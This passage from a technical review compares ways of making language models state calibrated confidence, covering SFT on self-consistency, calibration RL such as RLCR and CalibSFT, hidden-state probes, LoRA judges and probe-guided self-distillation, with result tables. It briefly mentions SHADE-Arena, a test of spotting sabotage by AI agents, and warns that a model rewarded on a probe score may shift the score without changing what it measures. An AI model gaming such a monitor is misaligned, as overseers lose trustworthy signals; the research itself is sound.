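In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) ran a preregistered test of a simple form of SFT on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the share of correct answers determined the confidence it would be trained to state, from 5% to 95%. Cacioli planned to keep only the questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

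The planned experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could fit its training data by stating 95% every time. Wang, Shi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they fine-tuned a model only on questions it could already answer.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control trained on shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501. The model's reported confidence was practically binary. Answers with 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time and answers with 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same as in the filtered run, so imitating wrong answers was probably not the main cause of the drop.

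The internal signal was available before any of this training. A linear probe on the original model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.805 at the position Cacioli had chosen in advance, and 0.837 at the best of the six positions tested. Cacioli also cites an AUROC of 0.999 for a score based on ten sampled answers, but that score is the number of answers a grader marked as right, so nobody could compute it for a new question without already knowing the answer.

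### Why RL rarely tries low confidence

RL has a related problem, because it trains the model only on confidence values the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong.

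They prove that the average push training gives to a confidence value's log-probability score is proportional to how often the model states that value. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 confidence 99% of the time and 0.30 the other 1%. Under the scoring rule, stating 0.30 scores 0.42 higher on average than stating 0.95, but the push towards 0.30 is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 25 times as large. With eight responses per question, a value stated 1% of the time would appear in only about 8% of the groups that GRPO compares.

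Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of SFT before RL. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the question's success rate and that response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers to a question are right, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the average target over all the responses is still 0.6. The training data include the same number of responses for each target value. The model is trained on the confidence for every response, but on the reasoning only for responses with right answers. This avoids the choice Cacioli faced between training on wrong answers and having no low-confidence examples.

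The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight maths benchmarks and eight others. RL uses the scoring-rule reward on maths problems.

| Training | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RL only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RL | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

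CalibSFT also improved AUROC and ECE when Wang, Luo and colleagues combined it with four other RL methods. On its own, it worsened AUROC outside maths while improving ECE.

They report that AUROC did not rise during RL without CalibSFT, and attribute this to the model using only a few confidence values. The table only partly supports this, since RL alone raised AUROC on maths from 0.719 to 0.824. Starting with few confidence values seems to limit how much RL can improve the ranking, but some improvement is still possible.

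### Long texts make the reward noisy

A biography contains many claims, and each needs its own confidence. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to list its claims with a confidence for each. They first tried a joint reward, summed over all claims, that gave a point for each true claim and added a Brier-type term for each claim's confidence. About 95% of the confidence values ended up above 0.9. AUROC was between 0.608 and 0.621, hardly better than the 0.605 before this stage.

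GRPO scores whole responses, and the responses it compares contain different claims. Lowering the confidence in one false claim from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the joint reward by 0.72, but replacing three false claims with true ones, all stated at 0.9, raises it by 5.4. Differences in content can therefore affect the reward much more than differences in confidence. As the model improves, true claims also become more common, which favours high confidence for every claim. Rewarding only the confidence didn't help either, and gave an AUROC of 0.602.

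DPO worked better because both responses in a pair could make the same claims. Another language model revised the confidence scores in a response to match whether each claim was true, and the model learned to prefer the revised version. AUROC rose to 0.648, and to 0.667 after a further stage that rewarded only true claims. DPO barely changed ECE, from 0.157 to 0.159, so it improved how the confidence scores ranked claims but not the scale of the scores.

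### New subjects and new ways of asking

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested how well confidence training transfers in GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured the share that gave the most common answer. They then converted this share into the accuracy that usually goes with it and used that accuracy as the SFT target.

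The gains were large on new questions from the training datasets. For GPT-4.1-mini on school maths, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy stayed about the same. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped the conversion and used the raw shares as targets, AUROC was about as good but ECE was much higher (e.g. 0.31 instead of 0.05 on MMLU-Pro). The ranking therefore came from the consistency of the answers, and the conversion only corrected the scale.

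They also trained the model to compare two questions and pick the one it was more likely to answer correctly. The table shows the quality of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence after each kind of training, measured on three datasets it hadn't trained on.

| Training | TruthfulQA, AUROC / ECE | Medical exam, AUROC / ECE | Legal reasoning, AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.58 / 0.33 |
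| Stated confidence | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.20 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training on stated confidence improved the ranking on all three new datasets, but by less than on the familiar ones, and it made calibration worse on TruthfulQA. Training on comparisons didn't improve the ranking of stated confidence, and training on stated confidence didn't reliably improve comparisons. Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini the best ranking on all three datasets. For Llama, training on both improved stated confidence, but comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone.

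Steyvers and colleagues conclude that a model learns the two tasks as separate routines, not as two uses of one uncertainty signal. They tested only outputs, so both routines could still draw on the same information in the hidden states. Training has transferred better between other tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, training a model to answer or delegate, with only binary labels, also improved its stated confidence. ESMA made a model's use of "I don't know" match its knowledge better under a prompt it had not trained on. Comparisons may transfer less well because they require two judgements and a way to relate them, whereas delegating, abstaining and stating a confidence each require a judgement about a single question.

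## On the same task, does a probe or training give better confidence?

In the few studies that compare training with probes on the same task, training has mostly given better confidence estimates, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question. However, the probes in the two main comparisons read only the last layer, and better-placed probes might have narrowed the gap. Some comparisons also train a separate judge, while others train the model that answers.

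### Three judges of the same answers

Kapoor and colleagues published an early comparison in 2024. Using about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, they trained the three judges described earlier: a probe on fixed hidden states, a LoRA adapter, and a LoRA adapter that answers a yes-or-no question in words. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. They tested the judges on MMLU, both in its usual multiple-choice form and as open-ended questions without the options.

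On multiple-choice questions, the probe beat confidence scores taken from the output. On open-ended questions, it did clearly worse than LoRA with a prompt. The probe also transferred poorly from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. LoRA with a prompt transferred so well that, after training on multiple-choice questions, it beat a probe trained on open-ended ones.

Two controls suggest why the probe did worse. In one, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the hidden states with general-purpose text embeddings from other models, and a classifier on these did about as well as the probe. So the probe seems to have got little from the last layer that wasn't available from the text. In the other, they kept the grades but swapped the model's answers for wrong ones, so that a LoRA judge could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. This judge also matched the probe, but did much worse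 than a LoRA judge that was given the real answers. Recognising hard questions is therefore enough to match the probe, but the ordinary LoRA judge must also have evaluated the answers.

These results don't show that fixed hidden states lack the information. The probe read only the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next token, and Kapoor and colleagues didn't report probes on earlier layers. A LoRA judge can also reprocess the question and answer in every layer, so it has more computation available than the probe, as well as more trainable parameters.

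A trained judge can still be poorly calibrated. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the adapted model's predictions close to the original's. Without it, average ECE was 0.299 instead of 0.108, although AUROC hardly changed (0.702 and 0.716). They also tested the prompted LoRA judge on 62 programming problems, a subject not in the training data. For Mistral 7B's solutions, AUROC rose from 0.662 when the untrained model was asked whether they were correct to 0.851 with the judge, and ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214. For Mistral's instruct version, AUROC also rose, from 0.471 to 0.702, but ECE got slightly worse, from 0.527 to 0.561.

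These results concern a separate judge, which can't affect the answers it grades, so they don't show that fine-tuning the answering model for calibration is safe. Training the answering model can change its answers and make the old grades wrong. If the model first answers a question correctly and a later update makes it answer wrongly, training on the old grade teaches it to be confident in a wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues point out this problem themselves.

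### Training the model that answers

RL avoids outdated grades because it grades new answers throughout training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared RL with a probe and with separate judges. They trained two models from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary RL, which rewards only right answers, and the other with RLCR, which also subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward. They fitted a linear probe to the last layer of the ordinary RL model and fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge that model's answers.

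The training questions came from a version of HotpotQA that supplies eight paragraphs with each question. A third of the examples include both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third include only one, and a third include neither. The table gives AUROC, Brier score and ECE on new questions of this kind, and their averages over six other datasets. The judge in the table is the one trained with the same loss as a logistic regression.

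| Source of confidence | Trained for confidence | HotpotQA | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, stated confidence | nothing | 0.50 / 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 / 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, answer probability | nothing | 0.72 / 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.42 / 0.42 |
| Ordinary RL with a probe | the probe | 0.55 / 0.24 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.38 / 0.38 |
| Ordinary RL with a judge | a second model | 0.66 / 0.22 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.27 / 0.24 |
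| RLCR, stated confidence | the answering model | 0.69 / 0.21 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.21 / 0.21 |

RLCR beat the probe on every measure. Compared with ordinary RL, its accuracy was slightly lower on HotpotQA (62.1% vs. 63.0%) and higher on the other datasets (56.2% vs. 53.9%).

The probe was a weak baseline, though. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 it would have scored by stating 63% for every answer. The same model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest in the table. The model computes those probabilities from its last-layer hidden states at the answer tokens, so the hidden states contained much more information about correctness than this probe extracted.

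Damani and colleagues say that answer probability performs poorly. Its scale is bad, since nearly every probability was close to 1, but a rescaling rule fitted to graded answers could have removed much of that error on HotpotQA. They didn't test one, so their results don't show that RLCR beats rescaled answer probability on the training task. RLCR's advantage on the other datasets is more convincing, because rescaling can't raise an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.68.

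RLCR also used more computation. The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence, and a typical HotpotQA response had 249 tokens. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, responses shrank to 113 tokens and ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the ordinary RL model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reward, and some from the analysis.

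The separate judge did better than plain RLCR on maths. Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems and tested on three maths datasets and five others. For one variant, they first fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Source of confidence | AUROC / ECE, maths | AUROC / ECE, other datasets | Accuracy, other datasets |
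|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL with a probe | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.30 | 52.5% |
| Ordinary RL with a judge | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 52.5% |
| RLCR | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.25 | 50.9% |
| SFT, then RLCR | 0.78 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.18 | 43.8% |

The variant with SFT had the best confidence, but its accuracy outside maths was almost nine percentage points lower than ordinary RL's. Damani and colleagues suspect that the SFT stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

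All these results come from one base model, and the benefit of confidence training varies a lot between models. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, also train the answering model, but with a loss on its probabilities for the confidence values 0 to 100. With qᵢ for the probability of stating i, and y for whether the answer is right (1) or wrong (0), the loss is

Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

This is the squared error the model would make on average if it sampled its confidence. For a wrong answer, the error is 0.98 if the model puts all the probability on 99, and 0.0025 if it puts it all on 5. After training on HotpotQA, ECE on that dataset fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

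Two results described above suggest that a well-chosen probe can rank answers better than trained confidence. The probe had the higher AUROC both in Cacioli's SFT experiment and when Sarfati and colleagues tested a calibration-trained Qwen3-8B on maths. Both studies tried probes at several positions. Cacioli's two scores were computed on partly different answers, though, because the training also lowered accuracy.

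### Probes against a rescaled output

Two studies from 2026 compare probes with output scores corrected using graded answers. Neither trains the answering model in these comparisons, so they show how much a probe improves on the least compute-intensive use of the same labels.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* scores confidence against how often a model answers a question correctly, rather than whether one particular answer is right. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share that were right as the target. If 60 of the 100 are right, a confidence of 0.6 gets a perfect score of zero. Scored against each answer separately, the same confidence would get an average Brier score of 0.24, because some answers are right and others wrong. The scores below are therefore lower than ordinary Brier scores would be.

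The probe averages the hidden states over the layers at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. It is compared with two measures from the model's output, its stated confidence and its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether it can solve the question, both corrected with isotonic regression. The table gives Brier scores on trivia, competition maths (AIME) and hard science questions (GPQA), with the probe's score before the slash and the score for the better of the two corrected measures after it.

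| Model | TriviaQA | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.110 / 0.167 | 0.109 / 0.154 | 0.107 / 0.121 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.116 / 0.148 | 0.058 / 0.090 | 0.157 / 0.124 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.103 / 0.081 | 0.097 / 0.055 | 0.146 / 0.090 |

The probe had the best score on all seven datasets for Olmo, on five for Qwen and on none for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence, with or without the correction, had the best score on every dataset, possibly because the model reasons before it replies. Asking it for a yes or no takes as many tokens as a full response, compared with one token for the other two models. It may have partly worked out the problem before rating itself, while the probe had only the question.

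The researchers conclude that probes offer the best trade-off between computation and performance, since reading one takes less computation than generating a single token. Their conclusion about computation is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that a probe is the most accurate choice for every model.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence scores to decide between a person's answer and a model's. It fits a linear probe and a small neural network to a middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B, at the last token of the model's answer. The table compares their scores with scores from the model's output, before and after Platt scaling.

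| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 → 0.072 | 0.198 → 0.184 |
| Neural network probe | 0.125 → 0.039 | 0.202 → 0.196 |
| Frequency of the answer in repeated samples | 0.130 → 0.037 | 0.222 → 0.197 |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.629 → 0.025 | 0.663 → 0.189 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 → 0.020 | 0.235 → 0.198 |

Before scaling, the probes were about as well calibrated as answer frequency and much better than the other scores. This comparison favours the probes, because they had already learned their scale from graded answers. After scaling, the output scores had lower ECE than either probe. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, by a small margin.

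A low ECE after scaling can mislead when the test mixes several tasks. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and it assigns 70% confidence to every answer. If the tasks have the same number of questions, its overall ECE is zero, but its ECE on each task is 0.2. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect for the output scores of other models. After scaling, ECE was 0.04 to 0.09 over all the questions but 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets.

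Shi and colleagues also trained a LoRA judge, which had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.141 for the linear probe. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and they decline to rank them. Both methods were also used to choose between a person's answer and Qwen's. On the seven datasets where both supplied scores, choosing with the probe was more accurate on four and choosing with the judge on three. Neither is clearly better, because the judge was trained on different questions, and on some datasets choosing with the probe was exactly as accurate as always trusting the person.

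### Errors the model makes every time

Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence often follows how consistently a model answers, so probes might have an advantage on errors that a model repeats. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company filings. When eight samples all gave the same answer, 15% to 23% of those answers were wrong. On these unanimous answers, probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output scores.

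Wang didn't train a model or a judge on the same questions, so the advantage may not be specific to probes. Shi and colleagues' LoRA judge also helped with repeated errors. On SHADE-Arena, a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents, 62% of the questions got five identical answers. The judge had an AUROC of 0.665 there, compared with 0.560 for agreement between samples.

### What carries over to new tasks

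*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether probes inherently transfer badly, as the results of Kapoor and colleagues and of Damani and colleagues might suggest. It varied one part of a probe at a time and compared 19 kinds of probe input on five models and seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The language models stayed fixed throughout.

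On new questions from the training dataset, simple linear probes on raw hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat. All probes performed worse on other datasets, especially when the question format changed, and probes on raw hidden states lost much of their lead. Probes on more compressed inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens or measures of how spread out the hidden states are, lost less performance. This is probably because raw hidden states also contain the format and topic of the question, which a probe can use to predict errors on familiar questions but which may be of little use for predicting errors on other datasets.

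Larger probes generally did worse on new datasets. This may partly explain why Kapoor and colleagues' probe, a small neural network on raw hidden states, transferred poorly. But their LoRA adapter had far more trainable parameters and transferred well, so size alone can't explain the result. The prompted judge may have had an advantage because the question "is this answer correct?" makes sense for any format, and the model could already answer it to some extent.

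Most of the benefit of the probes' training data came from the first 128 to 256 graded answers. Probes trained on grades from another language model were better than those trained on scores based on word overlap with the reference answer, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. Asking the model for a one-sentence explanation tended to make probes worse than asking for the answer alone, but longer reasoning restored some of the loss.

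Srey and colleagues also tested probes trained on the seven datasets on a much harder task, which was to check individual claims in longer texts about people, places, books and other subjects. The probes had no labels from these texts. On average, the best probes were about as good as methods that need no training, including ones that sample five responses, but for some subjects they were close to guessing. The methods' relative performance also varied from model to model.

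Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why RLCR transfers better. Writing about uncertainty may help the model reflect, the target keeps changing as the model improves during RL, and one model can use the same internal information for answering and for judging. Without the written analysis, ECE on the other datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, which supports the first reason. They didn't test the other two separately. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, so training the answering model doesn't solve calibration on new tasks either.

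### What each method costs

The methods also need different labels, access and computation. The label counts in the table come from the experiments above and would vary with the task.

| | Rescaled output | Linear probe | LoRA judge | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | graded answers to fit a simple rule | 128 to 256 graded answers for a useful ranking | about 1,000 graded answers | 20,000 questions with reference answers |
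| Access | output probabilities or stated confidence | hidden states of the answering model | weights of the judge | weights of the answering model |
| Extra computation per answer | little, unless the score needs repeated samples | less than one token | a second pass through a model | a written confidence, and about 140 more tokens for the analysis |
| After the answering model changes | check and refit the rule | check and usually refit | check on new answers | check, and repeat the training if needed |
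| What the user sees | a corrected score, if the application shows it | a separate score, if the application shows it | a separate score, if the application shows it | confidence in the text |

A judge can be a different model, so it needs only the text of the answer. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, Mistral 7B was even better at judging Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama 2 7B itself. But the judge may also need the text of the reasoning. When Shi and colleagues removed it, their judge's AUROC fell from 0.728 to 0.588.

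Fitting a logistic regression probe to saved hidden states is also far quicker than LoRA training, which took Kapoor and colleagues one to three GPU-days per run. A probe can estimate confidence while the model is still reasoning, without waiting for the model to state its confidence at the end.

A separate score can influence users only if an application displays it. Kapoor and colleagues gave 181 people an exam with Mistral's answers and various confidence scores. People agreed with the model more often when a calibrated score was high, but mostly ignored random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and did less for average accuracy.

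### Comparisons that are missing

There seems to be no matched comparison of DPO with a probe. The DPO studies described earlier compare it with other training methods or with the model before training. A fair test would start from one model and use the same graded answers to build the preference pairs and fit the probe. It would also need a probe refitted after DPO and rescaled outputs from the model before and after DPO, because DPO can change the answers as well as the confidence in them.

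Damani and colleagues did not compare RLCR with a probe on a middle layer, with its layer and token position chosen on validation questions. They also fitted their probe only to the ordinary RL model. A probe on the RLCR model would show whether calibration training had strengthened the internal signal, weakened it or only taught the model to report it. Nobody seems to have compared a prompted LoRA judge with a well-placed probe on the compressed inputs that transferred best, so it is unclear how much of the judge's advantage on new kinds of question comes from adapting the hidden states.

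## Can the model be taught to say what a probe reads?

A model can learn to state roughly the confidence that a probe reads from its hidden states. In the most detailed test, fine-tuning on a probe's scores removed most of the calibration error in stated confidence, even on unfamiliar sets of factual questions, although the probe remained more accurate. That test used the probe only to label training examples; rewarding a model for its probe score is riskier, because the model may change the score without changing what the score is supposed to measure.

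### What the probe adds

Xi and colleagues tested their probe on Qwen3-14B and on Ministral 3 8B, a reasoning model from Mistral. They fitted it only on answers to TriviaQA questions, then tested it on new TriviaQA questions and three other sets of factual questions. The probe beat stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score in every case, with an ECE 5 to 38 times lower. The largest difference was for Qwen on EntityQuestions, where stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and the probe 0.014.

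On TriviaQA, rescaling alone could have produced the lower ECE. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015. But the AUROC of the stated confidence stayed at 0.825, compared with 0.948 for the probe. The rescaling rule also transferred badly to the other three sets, where it left an average ECE of 0.274 because Qwen states similar confidence but gets far fewer of those questions right.

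The probe also detected more than the visible text shows. A classifier that used the response's length, hesitations, stated confidence and token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.858 on TriviaQA and 0.697 on the other sets, where the probe averaged 0.795. But Xi and colleagues didn't test one strong baseline, the probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer. A score of this kind made the gap small for Llama in *Inside-Out*.

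### Good at ranking questions, poor at ranking answers

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be unable to pick the best of several answers to one question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once. A probe gives every answer to the first question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the second a score of 0.1. Over all 20 answers its AUROC is 0.90, and it is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which of the ten answers to either question are right.

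The real probe is somewhat better than that. On questions where Qwen gave both right and wrong answers, the probe's AUROC among the answers to a single question averaged 0.650. But when a question has many wrong answers, one of them will often still have the highest score.

The table shows how this affects the choice among 32 answers. The last column is the share of questions for which at least one of the 32 was right.

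| Qwen3-14B | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, within a question | Accuracy, highest probe score | Accuracy, majority vote | Any answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

Choosing answers by probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote, which needs no hidden states. Counting how often an answer appears also ranked answers to the same question about as well as the probe did (0.637). The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer, so it is more useful for estimating confidence than for selecting answers.

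### From a probe score to a training example

Xi and colleagues developed Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation) to teach the model to write the probe's score itself:

1. The reasoning model answers each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions 20 times and states its confidence each time.
2. The probe estimates the chance that each answer is right.
3. A program overwrites the stated confidence with the probe's estimate, both after the final answer and where the reasoning mentions a number. The answer and the rest of the text stay the same.
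4. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rates how well the wording fits the new number. This removes responses that say "definitely" next to a confidence of 35, for example. Xi and colleagues keep at most one response per question, and only if it gets the top rating.
5. They fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of these responses with SFT, giving the tokens of the final confidence extra weight for Qwen.

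In the York example, the program changed "My confidence is around 85%" to "around 66%" and the last line from "York, 85" to "York, 66". York is the wrong answer, but the label is only meant to reflect how often answers with similar hidden states are right. The method also lowers confidence in right answers. When the model correctly identified Times Square as "The Crossroads of the World", its confidence fell from 95 to 73.

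The table compares the fine-tuned Qwen with other methods. "New sets" is the average over the three question sets not used in training.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA, AUROC / ECE | New sets, AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.825 / 0.178 | 0.715 / 0.542 |
| The same, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.825 / 0.013 | 0.714 / 0.274 |
| SFT on measured accuracy | 0.878 / 0.093 | 0.747 / 0.227 |
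| ConfTuner | 0.913 / 0.048 | 0.815 / 0.125 |
| Probe-SD | 0.928 / 0.024 | 0.783 / 0.113 |
| Probe-SD, question-level labels | 0.930 / 0.012 | 0.785 / 0.099 |
| The probe itself | 0.948 / 0.014 | 0.795 / 0.062 |

To make question-level labels, Xi and colleagues average the probe's estimates over all 20 answers to a question. This removes differences between answers to the same question, which the probe can't judge well. Ministral's ECE on the new sets fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with ordinary probe labels and to 0.089 with question-level labels.

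The new labels account for nearly all of the improvement. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned on responses that kept their original numbers, ECE on the new sets was still 0.522. The model fine-tuned on the new labels lowered its stated confidence more on some questions than on others. On the tenth of TriviaQA questions where the original model was least confident, it stated 67.5% on average but was right only 14.1% of the time, and the fine-tuned model stated 29.5%. On the most confident tenth, both models stated about 99%.

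Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 72.9% to 74.9%. It rose just as much without the new labels, and not at all when training started from the reasoning model, so the gain came from starting with the base version. Most of the gain reflects the model mentioning the right answer more often in its reasoning.

Anyone who can read the hidden states would still do better with the probe, whose ECE on the new sets was 0.062. Training may not require a probe, though. ConfTuner, which trains the final number directly on graded answers, had a slightly higher ECE than Probe-SD on the new sets but ranked answers better, with an AUROC above even the probe's. However, ConfTuner's result comes from a single run, and its confidence statements were less consistent. Among responses that also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases with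 ConfTuner and 0.1% with Probe-SD.

Xi and colleagues also tried RL with a reward like RLCR's. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 steps. They tuned this set-up only lightly, but the result fits the earlier finding by Wang, Luo and colleagues that RL has little to learn from when a model rarely states low confidence.

The experiment didn't include a new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show how the training affected the internal signal. The training produces a separate model, so one can keep the original model and its probe.

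### Why a less accurate label teaches better

Training on the average probe score for each question gave better calibration than training on the more obvious label, measured accuracy, which is the share of the model's ten answers that were right. On the new sets, the ECE was 0.113 with probe scores and 0.227 with measured accuracy. This was the result even though measured accuracy was the closer estimate of how often Qwen is right, with a typical error of 0.077 compared with 0.187 for the average probe score.

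A likely reason is that the probe's labels contain only differences the model can detect. Suppose Qwen's hidden states are nearly the same for two questions about obscure films, but Qwen always gets one right and the other wrong. Measured accuracy gives the questions labels of 100 and 1. Because Qwen can't distinguish such questions, it will learn to state each number about half the time, and it will be right only half the time when it states 100. A probe reading the same hidden states would label both questions about 50, and if Qwen learns to state 50, it is calibrated.

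Xi and colleagues tested this with two kinds of hybrid label. The first ranked the training examples by measured accuracy but used the probe's less extreme scores as the values. The second used the probe's ranking with the values from measured accuracy. On the new sets, the first gave an ECE of 0.233, no better than measured accuracy alone (0.228 in this repeat of the experiment). The second gave 0.145, so most of the benefit came from the probe's ranking.

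Nearly all of the improvement from the probe's ranking, 92% by Brier score, came from questions that the model almost never got right. The model stated an average confidence of 29% on these questions after training on measured accuracy, and 18% after training on the second hybrid. Training on measured accuracy also left the model further from its labels on similar training questions, which suggests that it couldn't learn those labels. Xi and colleagues consider this consistent with their explanation but not proof of it, and they ran the hybrid experiment only on Qwen.

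Repeating the whole procedure on multiple-choice questions from MMLU gave a similar pattern. ECE was 0.023 with probe labels and 0.109 with measured accuracy. When asked the same question several times, the model trained on measured accuracy also varied more than twice as much in its confidence, as one would expect if it had learned to alternate between high and low numbers.

A model trained on a probe's scores also learns the probe's errors. Xi and colleagues asked each MMLU question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong option in all four, the probe still gave it an average score of 0.67, and the fine-tuned model stated 0.69. Yax and colleagues found the same weakness in the judges they trained.

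The probe's scale can also fail on a different kind of task. On competition maths, where Qwen was right 94% of the time, the trivia probe ranked answers well (AUROC 0.864) but had an ECE of 0.398. The fine-tuned model ranked them equally well, with an ECE of 0.053. Its fine-tuning included no maths, so it must have combined the ranking it learned with some other information about how easy the problems were.

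### Teaching the score with LoRA

Cacioli's *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) applies the same idea to eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. These models nearly always stated a confidence of 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of them reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. The LoRA training used the probe's scores as targets, whereas Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B used the results of repeated answers.

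Models of 7 to 32 billion parameters trained on probe targets recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination in their stated confidence. A trained model can exceed its probe because, like a LoRA judge, it has more computation available than the probe does. At 70 billion parameters, two-stage training closed only 66% of the gap with the probe, and even that required reading the probabilities of the possible confidence values instead of the number the model wrote.

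The low ECE reported for this method, 0.042, also needs careful interpretation because it was measured after Platt scaling. The training itself mainly improved the ranking, whereas Xi and colleagues obtained a good scale directly from training.

Cacioli also swapped hidden states at the position where the model states its confidence. This transferred about 90% of the effect of training in either direction, while the same swap in the middle of the question had no effect. The result supports the view that the signal had been present but unused. However, the swap didn't affect confidence alone, since 17% of the answers also changed.

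A separate adapter can avoid this side effect. In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) trained one for Granite 3.2 8B, an open IBM model. They asked the model whether its answer was correct and fitted a probe, a small neural network, to its last hidden state. After temperature scaling, the probe had an ECE of 0.02. They rounded its scores to ten levels, from 5% to 95%, and trained the adapter to write the level as a digit from 0 to 9.

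Ordinary LoRA changes the computation for every token, including the question and answer, while activated LoRA changes it only from a short marker placed after the answer. The hidden states before the marker stay identical to the original model's, so a probe that reads them works exactly as before. Activated LoRA can also reuse the computations already stored for the conversation, which made it more than 20 times as fast as ordinary LoRA for most models on the longest prompts.

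This restriction did not reduce accuracy. The adapter's digit differed from the probe's by 0.49 on average, or about five percentage points of confidence, compared with 0.50 for ordinary LoRA. But these figures measure agreement with the probe, and Greenewald and colleagues don't report how well the adapter's own scores match the frequency of right answers.

### Copying the output's errors

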